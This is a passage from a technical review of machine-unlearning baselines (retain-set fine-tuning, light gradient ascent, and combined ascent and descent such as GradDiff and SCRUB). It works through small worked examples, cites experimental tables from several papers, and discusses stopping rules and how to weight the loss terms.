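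For example, suppose the retain set is one point with features (1, 0) and target 2, and the forget set is one point with features (0, 1) and target 3. The original weights are (2, 3), which predict both targets exactly. The retain loss is (w₁ − 2)², and its gradient at (2, 3) is zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and the forget loss at 0, whatever the learning rate and number of steps. Retraining gives the smallest weights that fit the retain point, (2, 0), which predict 0 for the forget point and give a forget loss of (0 − 3)² = 9. If the original training had stopped early at (1.5, 3), fine-tuning would correct the first weight but leave the second at 3, because the retain loss does not depend on it.

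The same thing happens when the two sets share features. Suppose the forget point has features (1, 1) and the same target, 3. The original weights are now (2, 1). Retraining gives (2, 0) again, which predicts 2 for the forget point because the model learns the shared feature's weight from the retain data. The retrained model's forget loss is 1 rather than 9, but the fine-tuned model stays at (2, 1) with a forget loss of 0.

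Ding and colleagues proved both cases in general. They also ran a simulation with 40 data points and 40 features, in which the forget loss stayed at zero whether fine-tuning used one retain point or 29.

### Experiments on whole classes and random images

The researchers then tested fine-tuning on ResNet-18 image classifiers, comparing it with SalUn and with their own method, retention-based masking, which freezes the half of the weights that matter most for the retain set. They report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the forget set and should match the retrained model's value.

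| Forget set | Retrained (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | SalUn (%) | Retention-based masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 8.36 | 99.78 | 99.98 |
| One class of CIFAR-100 | 100.00 | 12.04 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Random CIFAR-10 images | 5.80 | 0.18 | 2.38 | 3.24 |
| Random CIFAR-100 images | 24.75 | 0.11 | 27.75 | 23.53 |

After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 model still correctly classified about 92% of the images in the class it was supposed to forget. The retrained model classified none correctly because it had never been trained on that label. Fine-tuning kept retain-set accuracy at 99.92%, and its membership-inference score was 40.76%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. The paper's introductory table swaps the fine-tuned model's retain-set accuracy and membership-inference score. The full results table lists them correctly, which is consistent with the model's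 test accuracy of 94.41%.

Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement over fine-tuning to masking. However, both masked methods also train on random labels for the forget set, and fine-tuning does not. A control that trains on random labels without a mask would be needed to separate the two effects.

### When fine-tuning does forget

The result in the last row of the table differs sharply from the one in *Deep Unlearn*, where fine-tuning a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 matched the retrained model's forget-set accuracy. Much of the difference is probably due to the amount of training. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning took 2.5 minutes and retraining took 82, a ratio of about 1 to 33. In *Deep Unlearn* the ratio was about 1 to 5, and the researchers had searched for settings that brought the fine-tuned model close to the retrained one.

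The theorem doesn't rule out such a result, because it assumes that the original model fits the retain data exactly. Suppose a model with a single weight trains on a retain point with feature 1 and target 2, and a forget point with feature 1 and target 4. It cannot fit both, so training gives a weight of 3 and a loss of 1 on each point. Fine-tuning on the retain point moves the weight to 2 and raises the forget loss to 4, as retraining would. Mislabelled examples can create this kind of conflict in a real classifier that has not fully memorised them.

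With cross-entropy, a deep network's retain loss can become very small but never reaches zero, so fine-tuning always has some gradient to follow. The network also uses the same weights for the retain and forget sets, unlike the first linear example, where each point had its own. Large steps can therefore move the model far from its original solution. Further training then restores its fit to the retain set, but not its fit to the forget set.

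The choice of forget set also matters. Unlearning a random sample only requires removing what the original model memorised about particular examples, whereas unlearning a class requires the model to stop using a label altogether. Ding and colleagues' plots of the networks' internal features suggest that a class can have largely its own features, which is close to the linear case where the retain data have no effect on the forgotten weight.

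*Challenging Forgets* (2024) reports an intermediate result for random examples in image classification. Fine-tuning reached an unlearning accuracy of 3.91%, against 6.76% for retraining. But its test accuracy was also lower, at 90.62% against 93.28%, so general damage to the model may account for some of the apparent forgetting.

The same study tests a worst-case forget set, on which unlearning accuracy was 0.01% for the retrained model and 0.07% for fine-tuning. This close match doesn't show that fine-tuning removed anything, because the retrained model classifies almost every forget example correctly. A model could match it without any unlearning, as with MNIST in *Deep Unlearn*.

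### Fine-tuning only the last layers

Goel and colleagues proposed two variants that change only part of the network. CF-k, short for "catastrophically forgetting the last k layers", freezes the earlier layers and fine-tunes the last k on the retain set. EU-k, or "exact unlearning", also freezes the earlier layers but resets the last k to random weights before training them. The researchers reasoned that early layers mostly detect general features, such as edges, while later layers hold more information specific to the dataset. Early layers also take the most computation to train.

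The meaning of k in CF-k varies between papers. Goel and colleagues use it for the number of trained layers, but *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* uses it for the number of frozen layers. In a 110-layer network, CF-10 therefore trains 10 layers under the first definition and 100 under the second. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* avoids the ambiguity by stating that only the final layer is trained.

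Goel and colleagues tested both variants by deleting a class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. They measured how often a ResNet-20 still labeled images of that class correctly.

| Model | Deleted class still recognised, training images (%) | Deleted class still recognised, test images (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 97.3 | – |
| CF-1 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 4.43 |
| CF-10 | 15.6 | 9.3 | 5.22 |
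| EU-1 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 9.38 |
| EU-10 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 10.78 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.33 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer (CF-1) removed most of the model's ability to recognise the class, whereas fine-tuning a whole network removed very little in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The datasets and networks differ, and so does the amount of training. CF-1 took more than a third as long as retraining, even though it updated only one layer. A low score for "fine-tuning" on class deletion is therefore specific to the settings used.

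These scores can also overstate how much a model has lost. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of some training images between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and used the mislabelled images as the forget set. A model that has unlearned them should no longer confuse the two classes. EU-1 with a 110-layer network already looked as good as retraining on class deletion, but it still confused the classes on the label-swap test. Training more layers reduced the confusion. Since EU-1 had completely replaced the last layer, the remaining influence of the mislabelled images must have come from the frozen layers.

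CF-k is the appropriate control for a method that changes only the last few layers, provided that both train the same layers. EU-k is more useful for measuring how much influence the forget set still has in the layers that such a method does not change. Either can be a weak baseline. On the random forget set in *Challenging Forgets*, CF-k reached an unlearning accuracy of 0.02%, so it forgot almost nothing. EU-k reached 15.79%, well past the target of 6.76%, and lowered retain-set accuracy to 83.63%.

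Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, used all three forms of fine-tuning as controls on photographs of the retina. They wanted to remove the influence of images from one type of camera, and measured accuracy on new images from that camera and from others. The retrained model scored 0.55 on the forgotten camera and 0.71 on the rest. Fine-tuning scored 0.81 and 0.65, while CF-k and EU-k each scored 0.79 and 0.70. Their own method scored 0.10 and 0.51.

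They count 0.10 as a success because they want the model to misclassify images from the forgotten camera. If the goal is instead to match the retrained model, fine-tuning did better in both respects. But the results table omits the original model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused any forgetting.

### Language models

Lu and colleagues included retain-set fine-tuning as a control in their tests of DareU, a reinforcement-learning method. DareU rewards a language model for answers that a separate classifier does not trace to the forget set. They tested Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets: *TOFU*, with 10% of the questions as the forget set, and 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers in 20 subject categories, with one category as the forget set. The original models had learned each dataset through LoRA adapters, in 5 passes for *TOFU* and 15 for the abstracts. For the control, they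 trained the original models for one more pass through the retain set with the same settings.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores averaged over three runs. The retrained model's score is the target in both rows.

| Model and dataset | Set | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuning | GradDiff | DareU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, *TOFU* | Forget | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.772 | 0.419 | 0.407 |
| | Retain | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.601 | 0.797 |
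| Qwen3-8B, *TOFU* | Forget | 0.848 | 0.375 | 0.727 | 0.281 | 0.465 |
| | Retain | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.347 | 0.718 |
| Llama2-7B, abstracts | Forget | 0.825 | 0.172 | 0.646 | 0.243 | 0.456 |
| | Retain | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.763 | 0.442 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstracts | Forget | 0.779 | 0.170 | 0.494 | 0.207 | 0.405 |
| | Retain | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.582 | 0.430 | 0.659 |

On *TOFU*, one pass of fine-tuning closed about a quarter of the gap between the original and retrained models' forget scores and barely lowered the retain scores. With Llama2-7B, fine-tuning lowered the forget score by 0.136, compared with 0.501 for DareU. Further training on the retain set is therefore unlikely to explain most of DareU's effect. The control is inexact because DareU's retain term trains the model to keep the original model's output probabilities rather than to predict the correct text.

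On the abstracts, however, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's forget score by 0.285 and its retain score by 0.253, so most of the drop was not specific to the forget set. The model had already been trained on each abstract 15 times, and one more pass at the full learning rate probably disrupted its memory of the exact wording in both sets. With Llama2-7B, fine-tuning lowered the AUC of a membership-inference test only from 0.911 to 0.898, compared with 0.580 for the retrained model.

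Lu and colleagues combine the scores into one number by taking the difference from the retrained model on each set, subtracting it from one, and multiplying the results. For *TOFU*, they include a third set of test questions. On this measure, fine-tuning scored 0.702 with Qwen3-8B on *TOFU*, ahead of five of the six other baselines but behind DareU at 0.797. GradDiff scored 0.406, lower than the original model without unlearning, which scored 0.501.

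Fine-tuning overtook DareU in a further test with Llama2-7B, in which the researchers added paraphrases of the 400 forget examples to the retain set. The retrained model could learn the same facts from the paraphrases, so its forget score rose to 0.559. The original model scored 0.768, fine-tuning 0.599 and DareU 0.453. On the combined measure, fine-tuning scored 0.916 and DareU 0.797. Lu and colleagues present this test as evidence that DareU copes with overlapping data, and its combined score did stay high. But DareU removed more than retraining did, while one pass of fine-tuning came much closer to the retrained model's forget score.

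## Running the light gradient ascent control

Gradient ascent is fast because it trains only on the forget set, which is usually small. But it has no natural end point. A short run may change almost nothing, and a slightly longer one may ruin the model, so the result depends heavily on when the researcher stops.

### The update rule and its origin

Gradient ascent moves the weights along the gradient of the forget loss L_F instead of against it. If w_t stands for the weights after t updates and η for the learning rate, each update is

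w_{t+1} = w_t + η · ∇L_F(w_t).

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Golatkar and co-authors (2020) used reversed gradients as a baseline. Graves and co-authors (2021) recorded the weight updates during training, then subtracted the updates produced by batches that contained the deleted data. Thudi and co-authors (2022) studied when adding back a single gradient approximates removing an example. According to *Second-Order Information Matters*, Jang and co-authors were the first to study gradient ascent for large language models.

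### Why ascent runs away

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, its loss is −ln p, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. Ordinary training raises p, so it slows down as the model improves. Gradient ascent lowers p, so it speeds up as the model gets worse.

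For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and ascent changes a single logit directly with a learning rate of 0.1. Lowering the correct token's probability from 99% to 90% takes about 920 updates. Going from 90% to 50% takes about 100 more, from 50% to 10% about 30, and from 10% to 1% about 25. In a real network, the size of an update also depends on how strongly each weight affects the logits, but the decline accelerates in the same way.

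The loss also has no upper bound. It is 0.01 at a probability of 99%, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million, so ascent never settles. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse of models under ascent to this divergence. NPO, a later language-model method, was designed to remedy it.

Experiments in *Second-Order Information Matters* show how abrupt the collapse can be. The researchers trained models from two families, GPT-Neo and OPT, on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. They applied ascent to 128 of the training examples, and in another test to 256 examples in two consecutive rounds, always with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They measured accuracy on test questions and "exposure", which reflects how highly the model ranks a training text among 1,000 sampled alternatives. Each time exposure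 falls by one, the text's rank number doubles.

| Model | Accuracy change, 128 examples (points) | Exposure change, 128 examples | Accuracy change, 256 examples (points) | Exposure change, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | −3.50 | −3.03 | −12.9 | −3.53 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | −0.16 | −0.14 | −10.35 | −4.86 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | −0.33 | −0.28 | −6.97 | −5.09 |
| OPT 125M | −10.29 | −3.32 | −10.07 | −1.12 |
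| OPT 1.3B | −1.03 | −0.03 | −17.73 | −4.29 |
| OPT 2.7B | −5.11 | −0.27 | −18.49 | −5.57 |

Retraining lowered exposure by no more than 0.22 in any of these cases. For the two 1.3B models, ascent on 128 examples came close to retraining's effect on exposure (−0.10 for GPT-Neo and −0.05 for OPT) and lowered accuracy by about one point at most. Doubling the number of examples pushed exposure far past the target and lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points. The two 125M models had already overshot the target after 128 examples, so a number of examples that is light for one model can be far too many for another.

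### What makes a run "light"

The unlearning literature has no standard definition of "light" gradient ascent. A practical definition is a run with few updates, a small learning rate, clipped gradients and a stopping rule fixed in advance. Clipping scales any gradient longer than a threshold c down to length c. With plain gradient steps, T updates at learning rate η can then move the weights at most T × η × c in total, which gives a rough measure of how light the run is. This limit does not hold for Adam, which rescales the gradient after clipping.

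Because "light" can mean many things, a paper should report the number of updates, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, clipping threshold, stopping rule and size of the forget set. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the control had a reasonable chance of working.

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, document such a protocol for removing one class from an image classifier:

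1. Start from the original model and take up to 500 ascent steps on batches from the forget set.
2. Clip each gradient at a length of 1.0.
3. After every 100 steps, measure accuracy on the forget set and stop if it is below 0.1.
4. Choose the learning rate from seven values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², using the first class to be removed, and keep it for all the other classes.

The weights can move at most 0.05 at the lowest learning rate and 5 at the highest, so the budget varies a hundredfold within the search. The paper does not state whether the threshold of 0.1 means 10% or 0.1%. Its pseudocode also measures the accuracy of the original weights instead of the updated ones, so the stop would never trigger. Anyone who copies the protocol would need to correct this error.

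Kodge and colleagues removed ten classes from each dataset, one at a time, and averaged the results.

| Dataset and network | Other classes, original model (%) | Other classes, retrained model (%) | Other classes, after ascent (%) | Removed class, after ascent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 91.58 | 92.58 | 81.46 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.89 | 94.81 | 69.89 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 69.22 | 68.97 | 51.21 | 0.00 |
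| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 76.64 | 76.81 | 60.32 | 0.00 |

Gradient ascent reached the target of zero accuracy on the removed class but lost 10 to 25 points of accuracy on the others. The results also varied from class to class, with standard deviations of about 6 to 10 points, perhaps partly because all classes shared one learning rate.

The infrequent checks may have added to the damage. Because ascent accelerates, a model just above the threshold at one check can fall below it within a few updates and keep deteriorating for most of the next 100. Checking every few steps takes little compute when the forget set is small, and could make this control considerably stronger.

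### Stopping rules

The main options differ in the data they require and in what they hold fixed.

| Rule | When the run stops | Data needed besides the forget set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step count | After a set number of updates | None | The same count affects different models very differently |
| Utility floor | Before utility falls below a set level | Examples that represent the model's normal use | Ignores how much the model should forget |
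| Loss on unseen data | When the forget-set loss reaches the loss on unseen data | Unseen data of the same kind | Unsuitable for whole classes or unusual examples |

A fixed step count is the easiest rule to reproduce, but the right count can differ between models. In the PIQA results, 128 examples were about right for the 1.3B models and too many for the 125M models. A fixed count is still reasonable if the researcher tries several and reports them all.

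A utility floor might require accuracy to stay within two points of the original model's. The researcher measures utility every few updates and keeps the last version above the floor. Ascent still trains only on the forget set, because the other data are used only to measure utility. This is the most useful rule for a control, because it directly measures how much forgetting ascent achieves with an acceptable loss of utility. The researcher can then hold the new method to the same floor.

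The third rule relies on the same reasoning as approximate retraining: to a retrained model, the forget set would be unseen data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, give a mathematical justification for the case where the forget set is a random sample of the training data. If the forget set has n examples, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its expected accuracy on new data by ε or more is at most

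2 · exp(−2nε²).

With 500 examples, the chance of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is below 0.01%. With 100 examples, the upper bound on that chance is 27%, which is too loose to be very useful. The rule therefore works best with a random forget set of at least several hundred examples.

It is best to measure the loss on unseen data once, on the original model, before ascent begins. Ascent can damage performance on unseen data too, so a target measured during the run could keep rising.

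When the forget set is a whole class or a group of mislabelled pictures, ordinary test data give the wrong target. Even with a random forget set, the average loss can match the target while the losses on individual examples are far off. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that different examples unlearn at different rates, so each would need its own stopping point.

Kodge and colleagues use near-zero accuracy on the forget set as their threshold, which suits class removal but would badly overshoot on a random forget set. A very high forget loss is also an unreliable stopping point for knowledge removal, because a model with a high loss can still give unwanted answers, as the LLMU paper reports.

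### Experiments in Ascent Fails to Forget

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested whether any reasonable setting of gradient ascent would work. They trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10, then ran both ascent alone and ascent followed by descent steps on the retain set. Of their nine forget sets, three were random samples of 10, 100 and 500 images. For the other six, they estimated how strongly each training image influences the model's predictions on the other images and found the two dominant patterns in these influences (the first two principal components). For each pattern, they chose the 10, 100 and 500 images that followed it most strongly.

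They tested ascent alone with seven learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 0.05, and five durations, from one to ten passes. At their batch size of 64, ten passes through 500 images take only 80 updates, so even the longest runs were short. They tested the combined method with 48 settings. They trained 100 models for every setting and compared them with 100 retrained models.

Their measure, KLoM, is based on the classifier's margin on an image, which is how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. For each image, the researchers compared the distribution of margins across the unlearned models with that across the retrained ones. A score of zero means the two distributions are identical. They reported the 95th percentile over the images in each set, so a method could not score well by matching only the easy images. The measure needs many models. With 20 or 50 instead of 100, large differences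 appeared even on retained and validation images, where the original and retrained models should agree.

Most runs of both methods either left the model close to where it started or severely damaged it. The outcome also depended on the forget set:

- On images with high influence, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- On random samples, some ascent runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget set, but the models deteriorated significantly.
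- On a set of 100 images chosen by the second pattern, some combined runs improved the forget score without breaking the model. They cost about 25% as much as retraining, to remove 0.2% of the data.

A few ascent runs appeared to unlearn the smallest random sample, of 10 images, without harming the model. The researchers call this "the Ascent Forgets Illusion". Trying dozens of settings on an easy forget set and picking the best result can make ascent look successful, but choosing that setting required comparison with retrained models. The rule for choosing settings therefore needs to be fixed before the final scores are known.

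### How ascent can move away from the retrained model

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute these failures to dependence between the forget and retain sets. The two sets usually have a lot in common, so raising the loss on one also changes what the model has learned from the other. They analyse this in logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per feature, and add a penalty of strength λ on large weights. To simplify the mathematics, they use an exponential loss, so an example whose feature points to its correct label has loss e^(−w), where w is the feature's weight.

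In the simplest case each example has a single feature, and the final weight satisfies w · e^w = s/λ. The value of s depends on how common the feature is:

- For the original model, s is the feature's share of all the training data.
- For the retrained model, s is its share of the retain set.
- For combined ascent and descent with equal weights, s is its share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

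For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples form the forget set. The feature occurs in 200 of the 900 retained examples and 10 of the 100 forgotten ones, so s is 0.210 for the original model, 0.222 for the retrained model and 0.122 for combined ascent and descent. With λ = 0.01, the corresponding weights are 2.24, 2.28 and 1.87. Retraining slightly raises the weight because the feature is more common in the retain set than in the full data. The combined method lowers the weight, leaving it about ten times as far from the retrained weight as the original was.

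The same thing happens whenever the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set, unless it is very rare in the forget set. The first step goes in the wrong direction, so stopping early only limits the harm, and leaving the original model unchanged would be better. If the feature is more common in the forget set, lowering the weight is correct, but the combined objective then has no minimum, so the weight keeps falling until somebody stops the run.

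The researchers also studied examples that share two features to varying degrees. They could not solve this case exactly, but in their numerical results the combined method still moves away from the retrained model over a wide range of conditions.

A second example shows that later fine-tuning may not repair the damage. It has 14 points at four places along a line: five negative, four positive, one negative and four positive. The original model, a network with two weights, classifies 13 correctly and gets the negative point between the two positive groups wrong. The request is to forget two of the last four positive points. Retraining keeps essentially the same boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly.

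In the combined method, the ascent terms for the two forgotten points cancel the descent terms for the two retained points at the same location, as if all four had been deleted. The model then moves its boundary to classify the single negative point correctly and misclassifies the two positive points it should have kept. This solution is a local minimum of the retain loss, so further fine-tuning on the retain set does not move the model out of it.

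### Which claims apply to which method

The experiments cover both gradient ascent alone and ascent combined with descent. The result about random forget sets describes the retrained model, so it sets a target for any unlearning method. The combined method is the subject of both the local minimum example and the proof that unlearning can leave a model further from the retrained model than it was at the start.

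The logistic-regression result extends to ascent alone. In the example above, ascent also lowers the weight when it should rise slightly, and no retain term pulls it back. *Deep Unlearn* similarly found that gradient ascent left image classifiers further from the retrained model than the original models were.

Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its evidence. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that ascent on a random forget set inevitably harms the model, because a retrained model should be as accurate on the forget set as on test data. But the original model is often much more accurate on the forget set, so ascent should lower that accuracy to the test level and then stop. Their argument doesn't prove that ascent must damage the model before it reaches that level.

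The theoretical models are also very simple, as the researchers acknowledge. In the logistic-regression example, weighting the two average losses equally makes each forgotten example count nine times as much as a retained one. A forget term one-tenth as strong would move the model's weight slightly in the right direction. The researchers reply that, in their local-minimum example, a similar counterexample exists for any weighting of the losses. However, retain-set fine-tuning with no forget term would reach the retrained solution exactly in the logistic-regression problem, so that example is a better argument for running both controls than for rejecting all light ascent.

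The experiments also do not establish that dependence between the sets caused the failures in real networks. The images that were hardest to unlearn also had unusually strong influence on the model, which could make them hard to unlearn regardless of that dependence. The researchers suggest measuring the influence between the two sets directly and testing whether unlearning gets worse as that influence grows.

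### Using ascent as a control

A gradient ascent run that has collapsed the model is a weak baseline. A run stopped early is more informative, because any forgetting it achieves at acceptable utility can be achieved without a sophisticated method.

Pang and colleagues, for example, compared plain gradient ascent on *TOFU* with their own method, smoothed gradient ascent, which combines the forget examples with related harmless ones. On the 1% split with Llama2-7B, plain ascent lowered ROUGE-L from 0.985 to 0.482 on the forget set, close to the retrained model's 0.408, and from 0.982 to 0.920 on the retain set. Model utility fell only from 0.624 to 0.599.

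Plain ascent had a forget quality of 0.0068, and none of the nine published settings of the smoothed method did better. Both methods still produced models measurably different from the retrained model. But on OPT-2.7B, the smoothed method reached 0.405 against 0.054 for plain ascent, with slightly lower utility. Smoothing may therefore help on OPT-2.7B, though this result needs some caution because the smoothed method had nine chances to score well.

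*Second-Order Information Matters* used ascent in the same way in a test of how much memorised text a model could still reproduce. The researchers trained a 125M GPT-Neo model on medical records for 15 passes, selected 128 texts to forget, and prompted the model with the opening words of each. Before unlearning, the model reproduced 16 of them. Fine-tuning on the remaining data took over an hour, and the model still reproduced all 16. Ascent reduced the number to 8 in four seconds, while Fisher Removal, the study's most effective new method, reduced it to 4 in 26 minutes.

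Gradient ascent achieved two-thirds of Fisher Removal's reduction with a tiny fraction of the computation. The comparison doesn't include utility scores for these models, so Fisher Removal's larger reduction could reflect better targeting or just more damage to the model.

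## Combining gradient ascent with retain-set training

Gradient ascent alone damages the model's performance on other data because its updates don't use the retain set. Combined ascent and descent adds ordinary training on the retain set. It is still simple to implement, but like most new unlearning methods, it uses both the forget set and the retain set to remove the influence of the first while preserving performance on the second. Beating it is therefore better evidence for a new method than beating fine-tuning or ascent alone.

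### The objective and its named variants

As in the two-by-two design, the researcher minimises r · L_R(w) − f · L_F(w), where r and f are the weights on the retain and forget losses. If g_R and g_F are the gradients of those losses, a plain gradient step with learning rate η is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (r · g_R − f · g_F).

Doubling both r and f has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so the balance between the terms depends only on the ratio f/r.

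Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, introduced NegGrad+ as a stronger version of NegGrad, the usual name for gradient ascent in image work. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which tests unlearning on neural networks used in database systems, sets the balance with a single number β:

β · L_R(w) − (1 − β) · L_F(w).

Setting β to 1 gives retain-set fine-tuning, and setting it to 0 gives gradient ascent.

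Gradient difference (GradDiff) minimizes L_R(w) − L_F(w). Maini and colleagues credit it to Liu and co-authors (2022). It is equivalent to NegGrad+ with β = 1/2 and twice the learning rate. The weights on the two losses are more informative than the name, which depends more on the authors' field than on the method, though *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses "NegGrad+" for language models too.

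A third variant replaces the retain loss with a KL term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between reference probabilities q and new probabilities p is the sum of q_i · ln(q_i/p_i) over all possible outputs, and it is zero when the two match. Let K_R(w) be the average divergence between the original model's probabilities and the current model's on the retain set. Ascent with a KL term, which Maini and colleagues call KL minimisation, then minimises

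K_R(w) − L_F(w).

LLMU adds a third term to this pair. SCRUB also belongs to the same family. If K_F(w) is the corresponding divergence on the forget set, SCRUB minimises

α · K_R(w) + γ · L_R(w) − K_F(w),

where α and γ are adjustable weights. It moves the model away from the original's outputs on the forget set, whereas NegGrad+ moves it away from the labels. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes simultaneous ascent and descent as a strong baseline that is close in spirit to SCRUB.

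### Copying outputs instead of fitting labels

A retain term can train the model towards the correct labels or towards the original model's outputs. Suppose the original model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.7. With the ordinary label-based loss, the gradient with respect to that word's logit is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so training keeps raising the probability towards 1. With a KL term that compares the model's outputs to the original ones, the gradient is the current probability minus the original probability. This starts at 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so the KL term affects the word's probability only if it later moves away from 0.7.

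Fitting the labels can therefore improve a model that had not fully learned the retain set, as happened with some of the original models in *Deep Unlearn*. A KL term can only preserve the original model's performance, and it also preserves that model's mistakes, including those that came from the forget set. If mislabelled photographs taught a classifier to give retained cats a 10% chance of being chairs, the KL term keeps that chance at 10%, while training on the correct labels lowers it. Preserving such mistakes is a drawback for data removal, where the goal is to match the retrained model.

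When removing knowledge, the aim is often to preserve the original model's behaviour on other subjects. The KL term also doesn't need correct answers, so it can be computed on any suitable text. But it does need the original model's output probabilities, which requires either keeping a second copy of the model in memory or storing the probabilities in advance.

The two terms also differ at the start of the run. Before the first update, the current model is identical to the original, so the gradient of the KL term is exactly zero and the first step is pure gradient ascent. The KL term protects the model only after ascent has changed it. The gradient of a label-based term is also small if the model already fits the retain set almost perfectly, but it is rarely exactly zero.

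A control should use the same kind of retain term as the method under test. Otherwise, a new method with a KL term could beat GradDiff because of the KL term rather than its new way of forgetting.

### How the two gradients interact

The two terms can cancel for some weights and reinforce each other for others. Suppose a model has two weights, with a retain gradient of (2, 1) and a forget gradient of (2, −1). Descent on the retain set moves the weights in the direction (−2, −1), and ascent on the forget set moves them in the direction (2, −1). With r = f = 1, the sum is (0, −2). The changes to the first weight cancel, while both terms lower the second.

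For a small step, the change in a loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights. The table gives the changes per unit of learning rate.

| Procedure | Direction of the step | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-set fine-tuning | (−2, −1) | −5 | −3 |
| Gradient ascent | (2, −1) | +3 | +5 |
| Combined, r = 1 and f = 1 | (0, −2) | −2 | +2 |
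| Combined, r = 0.95 and f = 0.05 | (−1.8, −1) | −4.6 | −2.6 |

Fine-tuning alone lowers both the retain loss and the forget loss because their gradients point in mostly the same direction. Ascent alone raises both losses. Weighting the two equally lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, though each changes more slowly than under fine-tuning or ascent alone, respectively. With a weight of 0.95 on fine-tuning and 0.05 on ascent, the forget loss falls, so the step improves the model on the data it should forget.

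In general, a small step raises the forget loss only if f · |g_F|² is greater than r times the dot product of the two gradients, g_R · g_F. In this example, the forget loss rises only if f/r is above 0.6, and the retain loss falls only if f/r is below about 1.67. If the dot product is zero or negative, any positive weights will raise the forget loss and lower the retain loss. The useful range of f/r tends to narrow as the two sets have more in common, which is one way that dependence between them makes unlearning harder.

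The balance between the retain and forget terms also changes during the run, because the gradient for a correct token grows as its probability falls. If that probability is 99% on both sets, a retain weight of 0.95 and a forget weight of 0.05 make the retain term 19 times as strong as the forget term. Once ascent has lowered the forget-set probability to 1%, the forget term is about five times as strong as the retain term. A small forget weight therefore delays the runaway growth of gradient ascent but does not remove its cause. The retain gradient grows only when the model gets worse on the retain set, so some damage must occur before the retain term pushes back harder.

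### Weights, batches and step sizes

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, give the retain loss a weight of 0.95 and the forget loss 0.05. Because both losses are averages, the effect of these weights depends on the sizes of the two sets. Luo and colleagues delete one record at a time from datasets of 16, 64 or 256 records. With 16 records, the forgotten record has a weight of 0.05, and each of the 15 retained records has 0.95/15, or about 0.063. With 256 records, each retained record has a weight of about 0.0037, so the forgotten one counts about 13 times as much. A paper should therefore report the sizes of the two sets along with the weights.

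A second choice is whether both terms contribute to every update. Luo and colleagues compute both losses on the full data at each update. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example. SCRUB instead alternates between a full pass over the forget set and a full pass over the retain set, because Kurmanji and colleagues found that optimising both at once made the loss oscillate. It finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair any remaining damage.

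Alternating lets each retain pass address the damage from the preceding forget pass. But the order affects the result, because ending on the forget set may leave damage unrepaired, while ending on the retain set may restore some of what the model forgot. If a new method alternates and the control does not, the schedule alone could explain a difference between them.

Separate step sizes can also set the balance, but their effect depends on the optimisers. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) multiplies the forget step by c = 0.01. With plain gradient descent on both terms, this would be equivalent to weights of about 0.99 on the retain term and 0.01 on the forget term. But the paper uses Adam for the retain set, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and plain stochastic gradient descent for the forget set. Adam moves most weights by roughly the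 learning rate, however small the gradient. If the forget term has the same base rate, a weight with a forget gradient of 0.01 moves by only 10⁻⁸. The forget step would then be about 10,000 times smaller than the retain step, rather than 100 times.

The amount of retain data also matters. Maini and colleagues limit it so that the compute needed for unlearning grows with the size of the forget set. On the 1% split of *TOFU*, five passes through 40 forget questions use at most 200 of the 3,960 retained questions, so the retain term leaves out about 95% of the data it is supposed to protect. Using more of the retain set would make the control stronger but take more compute. The control and the new method should be allowed the same amount of retain data.

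### The first results on TOFU

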